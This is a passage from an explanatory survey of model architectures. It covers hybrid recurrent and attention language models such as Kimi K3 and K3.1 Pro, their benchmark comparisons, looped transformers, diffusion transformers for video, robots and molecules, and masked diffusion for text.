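Most controlled comparisons stop at about 8 billion parameters, but companies have since released much larger hybrids. In early December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, in which 69 of the 93 layers are recurrent. It scored about as well as the best closed model had three months earlier. But several other strong open models use only attention, and Moonshot has not published an attention-only version of K3.1 Pro for comparison.

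### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Raschka describes it as a production version of Kimi Linear, scaled up from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 69 layers that use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the delta-rule design with a separate decay for each key dimension, and 24 that use full attention. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* reports that every fourth layer up to layer 92 uses full attention, as does layer 93. Only 104 billion parameters are active for each token, because nearly every layer has 896 experts and runs 16 of them, plus two that are always on.

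Each KDA head stores a single matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, as codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, explains. With 96 heads in a layer and 2 bytes per number, the states of all the recurrent layers take

69 × 96 × 128 × 128 × 2 bytes = 207 MiB

whatever the length of the text. The full-attention layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one compressed vector per token and computes every head's keys and values from it. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, puts their cache at 27 KiB per token, or 27 GiB at K3's limit of about a million tokens. If all 93 layers used MLA, the cache would take about 105 GiB.

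The model card compares K3 with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest models Anthropic and OpenAI offered at the time. The table shows results from 12 of the card's tests. Results marked "Elo" are ratings from head-to-head comparisons, and the rest are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding** | | | |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
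| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| FrontierSWE (harder engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| SWE-Marathon (very long projects) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| **Agentic work** | | | |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks, Elo) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 |
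| AA-Briefcase (office projects, Elo) | 1548 | 1583 | 1495 |
| **Knowledge and reasoning** | | | |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 74.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 |

Across all the coding, agentic and knowledge tests on the card, K3 beat Fable 5 on 13 of 33 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 of 34. But Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), acknowledges that K3 performs worse overall than both models and that users will notice a gap. That assessment is probably a better guide than the count, because Moonshot chose which tests to report and ran the models in different agent software, usually its own for K3. Some of Fable 5's scores are also too low, because on certain tasks the service fell back, apparently to a weaker model.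 This happened on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, so K3's lead on that test is little evidence that it is the better model.

Among knowledge and reasoning tests, K3 trails furthest on Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt, where the questions are short and put little strain on memory. On AA-LCR, which requires a model to combine information from long documents, it scored higher than all five models it was compared with. BrowseComp also involves a lot of reading. K3 scored 91.2 there with a setup that condensed earlier material once it reached 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 with the full million-token window and no condensing. If the recurrent layers were limiting K3, we would expect its largest deficits to be on the tests with more to read. However, the 24 attention layers can do the exact lookups, so these results don't show how a purely recurrent model of this size would perform.

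### K3.1 Pro and its standing in December 2026

In October 2026 Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, which it made by giving K3 much more post-training. It kept the 69 KDA layers and replaced full attention in the other 24 with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small learned component, the indexer, scores the earlier tokens with little computation and selects up to 2,048 of them for the layer to attend to, or about one in 500 for a text of a million tokens. As Raschka notes, tokens that the indexer doesn't select remain available at the next step. The model therefore has to store all of them, so sparse attention saves computation without shrinking the cache. Raschka's figure for the cache rises from 27 to 33 KiB per token. The extra 6 KiB is what the indexer would need to store one key of 128 two-byte numbers in each of the 24 layers.

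On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives K3.1 Pro 65.7%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, in *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports a gain of 312 points over K3 on GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis had revised since July. On the usual Elo scale, a lead that large means winning about 86% of comparisons. K3 and K3.1 Pro have recurrent layers of the same design, and sparse attention mainly saves computation, so most of the gain must come from post-training. Such a large gain with nearly the same architecture is a good reason not to credit K3's scores to its recurrent layers.

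How close K3.1 Pro is to the best closed models depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 on the version of the Intelligence Index in use at its launch. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that only Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, on which Opus 5.5 again scored 58 but K3.1 Pro scored 46. This widened the gap between the best closed and open models from 3 points to 12.

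The new index bases 60% of its score on tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot train on. Open models may therefore have benefited more from the public tests in the old index. But Artificial Analysis also removed AA-LCR, on which K3 had done especially well, along with GDPval-AA and a scientific coding test, and added new tests of coding and scientific research.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a separate index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier. The true gap could be longer, because closed laboratories may have had stronger unreleased models.

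### The other hybrids

Other open-weight models of 2026 are hybrids like Kimi. The table gives the layer counts in Raschka's gallery for K3 and nine of these models. It leaves out layers that contain only a feed-forward part, which are counted separately in Nemotron's design.

| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 69 KDA | 24 |
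| Ling 3.0, larger version | 560 billion (25 billion) | 63 KDA | 9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5, largest version | 397 billion (17 billion) | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion (18 billion) | 34 KDA | 11, sparse |
| Upstage's Solar | 250 billion (15 billion) | 36 KDA | 12 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 124 billion (5.1 billion) | 35 KDA | 7 |
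| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion (12 billion) | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion (3 billion) | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion (all) | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 |

About three quarters to seven eighths of the layers in these models are recurrent. This range fits the small-scale experiments of Merrill and colleagues, who found that the proportion of attention layers matters little and the type of recurrent layer matters more. Nvidia uses Mamba-2 in its Nemotron models, Alibaba uses Gated DeltaNet in Qwen, and at least four developers besides Moonshot now use Moonshot's KDA.

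One of these is the team behind AliceAI, an 80-billion-parameter model with three KDA layers for every full-attention layer. In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02. The change also raised scores by 2 to 6 points in maths and by 2 to 4 in information extraction, a weak spot of recurrent models. The difference in loss between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid was 0.03, so the choice between two recurrent layers may matter almost as much as the choice between a transformer and a hybrid, although losses from different experiments are not strictly comparable.

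None of the 2026 models in the gallery is purely recurrent. Even the ones with the least attention, including the larger Ling 3.0, use it in one layer out of eight. The best-known purely recurrent language models, such as Falcon Mamba and xLSTM 7B, have about 7 billion parameters and are far behind the leading models. Hybrids made mostly of recurrent layers can come close to the best closed models. It is still unknown whether models at this level could do without their last few attention layers, but the recall results at smaller sizes suggest that they could not.

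### Leading models that use only attention

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro overtook Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Meta's Muse Wonder to take the lead among open-weight models. Neither of the overtaken models has recurrent layers. The MiMo model has 60 layers with sliding-window attention, which reach back only 128 tokens, and 10 with full attention. Muse Wonder has 46 sliding-window layers and 16 with full attention. Zhang, in a history of efficient attention, notes that developers have consistently combined sliding windows with some full attention. Like the hybrids, these models have limited memory in most layers and a few layers that can look up anything in the text.

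Other developers use sparse attention throughout. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model before K3, has 78 layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. K3 scored well above it on most tests, for example 67.5 against 46.2 on DeepSWE. But K3 has nearly four times as many parameters and uses 2.6 times as many per token, so we can't tell from the scores how much the recurrent layers helped.

Attention-only models can save as much memory as hybrids. DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, compresses its cache so that the part that grows with the text takes only 9.6 KiB per token. K3's cache takes 27 KiB per token, even though most of its layers do not have one, and GLM-5.2's takes 93 KiB. Reducing cache size is therefore a good reason to replace ordinary full attention, but it is not by itself a reason to choose recurrence.

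### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax adopted a hybrid early and then abandoned it. Its first large models of 2025 had seven layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. In October 2025 it released M2, which used full attention in every layer. MiniMax explained that its small hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but larger ones were clearly worse at problems that require a chain of several facts. The controlled comparisons may have missed the same weakness, since most of them used small models and short benchmarks.

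MiniMax also objected that linear attention was more sensitive to rounding and hard to combine with prefix caching, which saves work when many requests begin with the same text. For example, a coding agent may send the same 50,000 tokens of instructions and code at every step and add a few lines at the end. A transformer can reuse its existing cache for those tokens. With recurrent layers, the server can resume only from points where it saved a copy of the state, which is also a problem when draft tokens are rejected.

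By 2026, developers had a working solution to this problem. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes software that manages both the ordinary cache and a recurrent state that the model overwrites as it runs. Moonshot contributed its own version of prefix caching for KDA to vLLM, another widely used program for running models. Moonshot reports that more than 90% of the input in coding work comes from the cache. At launch, it charged $0.30 per million tokens for cached input and $3.00 for new input, so input that was 90% cached cost an average of $0.57 per million tokens.

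The objection about quality is harder to assess because MiniMax's hybrids used an older kind of linear attention, which lets old entries fade at a fixed rate and has no delta rule to correct them. Their failure may not carry over to KDA or Gated DeltaNet, and K3's strong results on long documents suggest that it does not. MiniMax still has not returned to recurrence. Its M3 model of June 2026 has 57 layers of sparse attention and 3 of full attention, and all 60 layers of its October successor use sparse attention.

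In August 2026, Z.ai built GLM-5.3-Flash mostly from recurrent KDA layers, but its larger GLM-5.4, introduced in November, uses sparse attention and no recurrent layers. Developers are still experimenting and are not moving steadily from one design to the other.

### What is known about closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the detailed designs of their leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 could be a pure transformer, a hybrid or something else, and its high score is not evidence for any of these designs. Comparing K3 with Fable 5 shows how close an openly described hybrid has come to the best available model, but not whether recurrence works better than attention.

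General descriptions also do little to show whether a model has recurrent layers. Google called its 2025 Gemini 2.5 models mixture-of-experts transformers, but that term doesn't rule out recurrent layers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* uses the same term for K3, and three quarters of K3's layers are recurrent.

K3's design is public, but the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency that Moonshot claims over the earlier K2 combines the effect of changing the sequence mixer with the effects of many other changes, including those to the optimiser and the training data.

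### Looped transformers

Two models released in November 2026 use recurrence in a different sense. In a looped transformer, some layers run several times for each token with the same weights. The recurrence is over depth, because the output of a group of layers goes back in as input to the same group. Writing r for the number of the pass, the two kinds of recurrence are

$$\text{over text: }S_t=f(S_{t-1},x_t)\qquad\text{over depth: }x_t^{(r+1)}=F\big(x_t^{(r)},\text{earlier tokens}\big)$$

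A looped transformer repeats its layers a set number of times at each token and still uses attention to get information from earlier tokens. It can therefore process all the tokens in parallel during training, like any other transformer.

GLM-5.4 has 78 distinct layers. It runs the first 26 once, the next 28 twice and the last 24 once, so each token goes through 106 layers:

26 + 2 × 28 + 24 = 106

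On the second pass, each repeated layer attends to the keys and values it selected on the first pass and to a separate window of the latest 128 tokens, so the long-range cache does not grow. Raschka estimates this cache at 93 KiB per token, the same as for GLM-5.2, which runs each of its 78 layers once.

Inkling 2 Mini, a smaller model with 26.4 billion parameters, has 24 distinct layers. It runs the middle 12 three times, so each token passes through 48 layers in total. Every pass starts from the output of the first six layers, and the second and third passes also receive a signal from the previous pass, which a learned gate can weaken. Each token uses 3.4 billion distinct parameters, but repeating layers raises the computation to that of a model using 5.4 billion. Looping makes a network deeper without adding parameters, but it increases computation. Nvidia released a looped model with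 4 billion parameters in October that runs 20 of its 36 layers twice.

Extra depth could help with problems that take many steps, but a fixed number of passes does not remove the theoretical limit on state tracking. The limit applies to GLM-5.4 just as it would to an ordinary 106-layer transformer. To follow a shell game of any length in one reading, a looped transformer would need more passes for longer games, although the number of passes could grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of swaps.

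## How do diffusion transformers work, and what can they do with images, video and robots?

A diffusion transformer runs its whole network many times and revises the entire output on each run, whereas a looped transformer repeats some of its layers before it produces each token. Most recent video generators with published designs are diffusion transformers. They make convincing short clips but are unreliable at puzzles that take several correct steps in a row.

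### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, developers damage clean samples with random noise, and the network learns to work out which noise they added. Let $x_0$ be one number from a clean image and ε a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At noise level t, the damaged number is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is a constant that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. The network receives $x_t$ and t, and the loss is the squared error of its guess at the noise:

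$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2$$

Suppose the clean number is 2, the noise is −1 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64. The damaged number is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1. If the network guesses that the noise was −0.8, the loss is 0.04. The guess also implies a clean value of (1 + 0.6 × 0.8)/0.8 = 1.85.

Generation starts from pure noise, so there is no clean value to recover and the network has to settle on one. Imagine that half of the training samples were 2 and the other half −2, and that the network makes the best possible guess at every noise level. We start with a value of 0.5 under heavy noise:

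| Weight of signal / noise | Current value | Best guess at the clean value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 / 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.63 | 1.66 |
| 0.80 / 0.60 | 1.06 | 2.00 |

At the first noise level, a value of 0.5 is 65% likely to have come from 2 and 35% likely to have come from −2. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the weighted average, 0.59, which resembles neither kind of sample. In an image, such an average looks like a blur. The model therefore mixes its first guess with a smaller share of the noise it has just estimated, which gives 0.63, and guesses again. Repeating these steps from 0.5 leads to 2, while starting from −0.5 leads to −2. The original procedure also adds a little fresh noise after each step.

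Flow matching is the common current variant, and Alibaba used it to train Wan2.2, an open video model that appears in several experiments below. It mixes signal and noise along a straight line, and the network predicts the direction of that line, called the velocity:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-(\epsilon-x_0)\rVert^2$$

With the same clean number and noise, the halfway point is 0.5 and the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. Moving back from t = 0.5 to t = 0 gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, the clean number. A real network can predict only the average velocity over all the samples that fit its input, so it still needs several steps.

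### The diffusion transformer

Early diffusion models for images used a convolutional network called a U-Net. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) replaced it with a nearly standard transformer. A separate network first compresses a 256 by 256 pixel image into a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position. The system then cuts this grid into 2 by 2 patches and turns each patch into a token, which makes 256 tokens. Position encodings mark where each patch belongs. The transformer has no causal mask, so every patch attends to every other. The last layer predicts the noise in each patch, and after the final denoising step a decoder turns the grid back into pixels.

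The network also takes the noise level and a description of what to draw as inputs. Peebles and Xie used a category label, such as a breed of dog, as the description. They combined the label and the noise level into one vector. Each layer uses this vector to compute how much to scale and shift its inputs and how strongly to add its outputs. After 400,000 training steps, this method nearly halved the error compared with supplying the label and noise level as two extra tokens. Newer models take a text prompt, which a separate language network usually converts into vectors.

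To make the output follow a label or prompt more closely, the model predicts the noise once with the label or prompt and once without, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. If the prediction is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, a guidance strength of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.1.

Peebles and Xie trained 12 versions, combining four network sizes with three patch sizes. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower score is better. FID fell steadily as computation per pass increased. Both larger networks and smaller patches helped, even though halving the width of a patch quadruples the number of tokens while leaving the number of parameters almost unchanged. The largest version reached an FID of 2.27, the best result at the time. FID measures how realistic images look,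 so these results don't show whether reasoning improves in the same way.

A diffusion transformer has the same attention formula, feed-forward parts and residual stream as a GPT-style transformer. The differences are in what goes in, what comes out and how often the network runs:

| | GPT-style transformer | Diffusion transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary | Patches of continuous numbers |
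| Each token attends to | Itself and earlier tokens | All tokens |
| Extra input | None | The noise level |
| Output at each position | Probabilities for the next token | Predicted noise or velocity |
| Training loss | Negative log probability of the next token | Squared error |
| One pass during generation | Adds one token | Revises the whole sample |

Diffusion transformers need a lot of computation because they update every token at every denoising step. Peebles and Xie used 250 steps, so an image of 256 tokens takes 64,000 token updates, while a GPT-style transformer with a KV cache processes each token once. However, a graphics processor can update all the tokens within a step at the same time.

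### Chimera: a diffusion transformer with few attention layers

Long videos contain so many patches that full attention requires a lot of computation, as it does with long texts. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adopts Kimi Linear's mix of three Kimi Delta Attention layers for every full-attention layer. The model has 11 billion parameters, with 2 billion active for each token, and was trained with flow matching on images and video.

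The recurrent layers read the prompt first and then the patches, frame by frame and row by row. A patch at the top of a frame therefore gets no information from the patches below it until the next attention layer, which works in both directions. Unlike DiffuMamba, Chimera has no backward recurrent layer to make up for this. Before each recurrent update, a small convolution mixes every patch with its neighbours in space and in earlier frames.

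Chimera reached the training loss of a comparable full-attention model with 7.3 times less computation. Without its mixture of experts, the advantage was 1.7 times, so most of the gain came from the experts rather than the sequence mixer. The mixer's benefit is clearer in speed. At 255,000 tokens, the hybrid ran 2.14 times as fast as a matched version with full attention in every layer. Chimera also generated 30-second videos after training only on 5-second clips, and the FID of its frames rose by just 6.5% by the final five seconds.

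In this model, a hybrid mixer developed for autoregressive text also works for denoising video. Diffusion transformers also seem to scale much like language models. For images, Ge and colleagues found that the best model size grows roughly with the square root of the available computation, so ten times the computation calls for a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as many tokens.

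### Short clips, and puzzles solved in pictures

The commercial video models tested in He, Wei and colleagues' *VGI-Bench* (2026) generate clips of 5 to 10 seconds at 1280 by 720 pixels, for $0.08 to $0.20 per second of video. OpenAI's Sora 2 also generates matching speech and sound effects. Companies disclose little about these systems, so their scores are better evidence about video generators in general than about any particular network.

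The claim that video models can reason became prominent with *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Google's Veo 3 a starting image and an instruction, without training it on the task, and examined more than 18,000 of the resulting videos. Veo 3 could outline objects, find edges, complete symmetrical patterns and move a circle through a maze. Given ten attempts at each 5-by-5 maze, it solved 78% of the mazes at least once, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. This measure is generous, since a model that succeeded in 14% of its attempts at every maze would also reach 78%. On analogies that required rotating or reflecting a shape, Veo 3 did worse than random guessing.

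Later maze results vary widely. *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025) reports that Sora 2 solved 87% of its mazes, but each model attempted only 75 puzzles of five kinds, and 87% is consistent with 13 of 15 mazes. In Tong, Mou and colleagues' *Thinking with Video* (2025), Sora 2 solved 13.3% of mazes. In *MMGR* (2025), Veo 3 scored 0% on mazes of 6 by 6 to 9 by 9 cells, although it reached the goal in 14% of them. Most of its videos showed movement through walls or changes to the maze. A video model's maze score therefore depends heavily on whether the scoring checks the route or only the ending.

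A benchmark by He and colleagues tests both. It has 27 kinds of task, such as packing a bag or folding a flat net into a solid, and includes only tasks that at least one current model could sometimes do. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 did best, scoring 51.0 out of 100 when partial success counted. It completed tasks without breaking any rule only 14.0% of the time, compared with 6.2% for Sora 2, 5.3% for Veo 3.1 and 97.1% for people. The gap with people is somewhat inflated, because they could draw or describe a solution instead of producing a flawless video. The scores also come from an automatic judge that agreed with human preferences only 73% of the time.

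*VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using a fixed scoring program for each of 100 tasks. The ranking was similar, with Seedance 2.0 scoring 0.499 out of 1 and Veo 3.1 scoring 0.309. *ViDecide* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer Seedance 2.5 still makes physically impossible moves when asked to rearrange objects.

### How much of the reasoning comes from a language model?

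Many commercial video generators pass the user's prompt through a language model, which rewrites it in more detail before the diffusion network starts. If the prompt poses a problem, the language model can solve it and include the solution in the rewritten prompt, leaving the diffusion network only to draw it. Wiedemer and colleagues suspect this explains Veo 3's success at Sudoku.

Tong and colleagues tested the idea with Wan 2.5, which lets users turn the rewriter off. On school maths problems, its written answers were correct 78.4% of the time with the rewriter and never without it. They could not run the same test on Sora 2, which gave the right spoken answer to 98.9% of these problems. But they examined 115 text-based problems that Sora 2 had answered correctly and found that only 14% of its on-screen solutions were fully correct, while 43% were unreadable or illogical. A system that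 had worked out the answers on screen should have done better, so the diffusion network was probably illustrating answers that a language model had already found.

The rewriter is unlikely, however, to be responsible for Veo 3's successes on visual puzzles. Wiedemer and colleagues gave the same pictures of mazes and symmetrical patterns to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, and it could not reliably solve them. Tong and colleagues compared Sora 2 with three language models on a wider range of tasks. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

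| Task | Sora 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging points, lines and shapes by eye | 40.2 | 26.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |
| Mazes | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Completing symmetrical patterns | 81.9 | 94.9 | 98.5 | 80.1 |
| Completing gradual changes in colour or size | 51.9 | 83.7 | 66.7 | 69.9 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (inferring rules from examples) | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
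| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 57.6 | 86.4 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 36.7 | 88.0 | 94.6 | 87.0 |

Sora 2 was ahead only on mazes and on judging geometry by eye, and its geometry lead depends on the scoring method. It scored 40.2% when the answer was decided by a majority vote over the video's frames, but 33.4%, below Claude, when only the last frame was used. Puzzle format also matters. When Wiedemer and colleagues presented small mazes as text, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3, though Gemini fell behind on 9-by-9 mazes. All three language models are now more than a year old, so newer ones may have closed the gaps on visual tasks.

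One response is to divide the work. In *Plan-X* (2025) and *Bernini* (2026), a language model that can process images plans the content of a video, and a diffusion transformer renders it. But better planning may not be enough for puzzles. When He and colleagues wrote the full solution into the prompt, scores improved only modestly, because the video models often failed to carry it out.

### Is denoising a form of reasoning?

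Wiedemer and colleagues compared the frames of a video to the written steps of a language model's reasoning. The analogy is imperfect, because a standard video diffusion model generates all the frames together. In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that the reasoning takes place across denoising steps. After each step, they decoded the model's current guess at the finished video. In a maze, early guesses often showed several routes at once, and all but one faded as denoising continued. In 72% of 200 examples, they saw either several candidate solutions or several states laid over one another.

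Overlapping candidates are also mathematically expected for any ambiguous image. In the numerical example above, the first guess lay between 2 and −2 because the network was averaging, and it then moved to 2 without any check that 2 was right. Wang and colleagues reply that the candidates were sensible solutions to the task, and that a model trained on puzzles showed more of them than ordinary video models did. This suggests that the network had learned which moves were plausible, but it doesn't show that the network searches among them.

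They also replaced the video with pure noise, either in every frame at one denoising step or in one frame at every step. The first change cut the score from 0.685 to below 0.3, and the second lowered it much less. But the first erases everything the model has worked out so far, while the second leaves nearly all of the video intact, so the comparison is weak evidence about where reasoning happens.

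A model that reasons should sometimes correct its mistakes. Wang and colleagues give examples of this, but when He and colleagues tracked four open models, fewer than 1% of the videos changed from a wrong solution to a correct one between any two of the steps they compared. Between steps 10 and 20, about 25% changed from one wrong solution to another. After that, the models mostly added detail to the solution they already had.

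### Training video models on puzzles

Much of the weakness comes from what these models have learned. Wan2.2 scored 0.182 on Xu and colleagues' tests, and 0.670 after they trained it on 250 kinds of computer-generated puzzle. On kinds of puzzle left out of the training, its score rose from 0.207 to 0.532. Training on an earlier collection of these puzzles also raised Wan2.2's scores in tests by He and colleagues, who used their own realistic images. The score rose from 15.3 to 55.8 on tasks with a similar structure to the training puzzles, but only from 29.2 to 35.4 on tasks with a different structure. The model's skills seem to carry over more readily to new images than to new kinds of problem.

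Zhang and colleagues changed the generation procedure as well as the data. Their model, ViDecide, denoises one short segment at a time, with each segment conditioned on all the earlier ones, and generates a special frame when it has finished. It therefore proceeds in order, much as a language model does. They also trained it more often at high noise levels. When there is little noise, the network can already make out the next state of the puzzle and learns mainly to sharpen it. When there is a lot, it has to work out the next move. To shift the training towards high noise, they replaced each noise level t′ with

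$$t=\frac{s\,t'}{1+(s-1)\,t'}$$

With s = 5, for example, a level of 0.5 becomes 0.83. In a last phase of training, the model started from just before the mistake in each of its failed attempts and learned a continuation that had worked.

Together, these changes raised the share of puzzles solved without any illegal move from 23.3% to 83.8%. The best earlier method reached 67.8%. Generating in segments with a flexible ending scored 48 points higher than generating all the frames together. Ordinary video models therefore score low partly because of how developers train and run them, and not because of a fixed limit of diffusion transformers. But ViDecide learned from thousands of solved examples of each task, and for some games Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model. A current language model can attempt a new kind of puzzle from a description alone.

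### Interactive worlds, robots and molecules

A world model predicts how a scene will change in response to actions. An interactive one cannot denoise a whole clip at once, because later frames depend on what the user does next. Oasis, which the companies Decart and Etched released in 2024, is a diffusion transformer that generates a Minecraft-like game frame by frame from keyboard and mouse input. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, can keep a generated world going for a few minutes, although the company did not say whether it uses diffusion. Recurrent layers could be useful here because they already process frames in order, and Ge and colleagues suggest this use for Chimera.

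Zhang and colleagues also tested ViDecide on planning for a simulated two-armed robot that had to stack and sort blocks. ViDecide solved 78.0% of the tasks, compared with 63.9% for the best earlier method. It outputs a video of the robot doing the task, so a real robot would need another component to turn the video into movements.

Other systems generate the movements directly. In π0, which Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024, a vision-language model processes the instruction and the camera images. A smaller transformer trained with flow matching then turns random noise into the next 50 motor commands in ten steps. Diffusion suits this job because motor commands are continuous numbers and there are often several good ways to pick something up. A network trained to output a single best guess might average a grasp from the left with one from the right and miss the object.

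AlphaFold 3, published by Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs in 2024, uses diffusion to predict the structure of molecules. During training, noise is added to the positions of atoms, and a network that includes a transformer learns to recover the true positions. The network learns local chemistry, such as bond lengths, from small amounts of noise and the overall shape from large amounts. A separate network first processes the molecules' sequences and supplies information about which parts are likely to be close together. Like image generators, AlphaFold 3 can produce plausible but wrong detail. Early versions produced neat structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. Its developers reduced the problem by training it partly on predictions from an older AlphaFold model, which show such parts as loose loops.

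## Can diffusion models write and reason as well as models that produce one token at a time?

Diffusion models can write fluent text, solve competition maths problems and produce working code, but the best of them still score below the best autoregressive models. Their clearest advantage is speed. Serving a single user on one graphics processor, Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma writes about 1,500 tokens a second, roughly five times as fast as Gemma 4, the autoregressive model Google converted to make it. But it does worse than Gemma 4 on all 20 benchmarks Google reports for both.

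### Learning to fill in blanks

An image with a little noise on it is still recognisable, but there is no word halfway between "Warsaw" and "Paris". Most text diffusion models therefore use masked diffusion, the method behind LLaDA, which hides tokens and trains the network to restore them. For each training text, developers pick a random share t between 0 and 1 and replace each token with a mask with probability t. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, use the loss

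$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i:\,x_t^i=\text{mask}}\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\right]$$

where $x_0$ is the original text, $x_t$ is the version with blanks, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts, values of t and choices of which tokens to hide. Suppose t is 0.5 and "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" loses "Curie", "born" and "Warsaw". If the network gives these words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, their negative logarithms add up to 1.83, and dividing by t gives 3.67. The division makes up for the fact that a small t leaves few blanks to contribute to the sum.

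When the model writes a reply, it predicts every blank in each pass but keeps only the predictions it is most confident about.

### Two blanks that depend on each other

Suppose the next two words after "The painting shows a" are "red sunset" half the time and "blue moon" the other half. With both words hidden, the best possible network gives "red" and "blue" 50% each for the first blank, and "sunset" and "moon" 50% each for the second. If the model fills both blanks in the same pass, it draws each word without knowing what it drew for the other:

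| | sunset | moon |
|---|---|---|
| **red** | 25% | 25% |
| **blue** | 25% | 25% |

Suppose a diffusion model's training text contains "red sunset" and "blue moon" equally often, and the model fills in two blanks at once, choosing each word independently. Half of the results will be "red moon" or "blue sunset", which never occur in the training text. A better network would not help, because the probabilities for each blank are already correct. If the model instead fills in "red" first and runs again, it can give "sunset" a probability of 100%. But this takes two passes for two words, which is no faster than autoregression.

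A diffusion model saves time only where it can safely fill several blanks at once. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule for finding these blanks using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the model gives one token a probability of 1. The model accepts predictions in order of increasing entropy and stops once the total entropy of the accepted predictions exceeds 0.1. Each blank in the painting example has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, so the model would accept one word and leave the other for the next pass. In predictable text, such as the brackets and field names of a data file, it can accept most of the tokens at once. DiffusionGemma needed only two or three passes for one such example.

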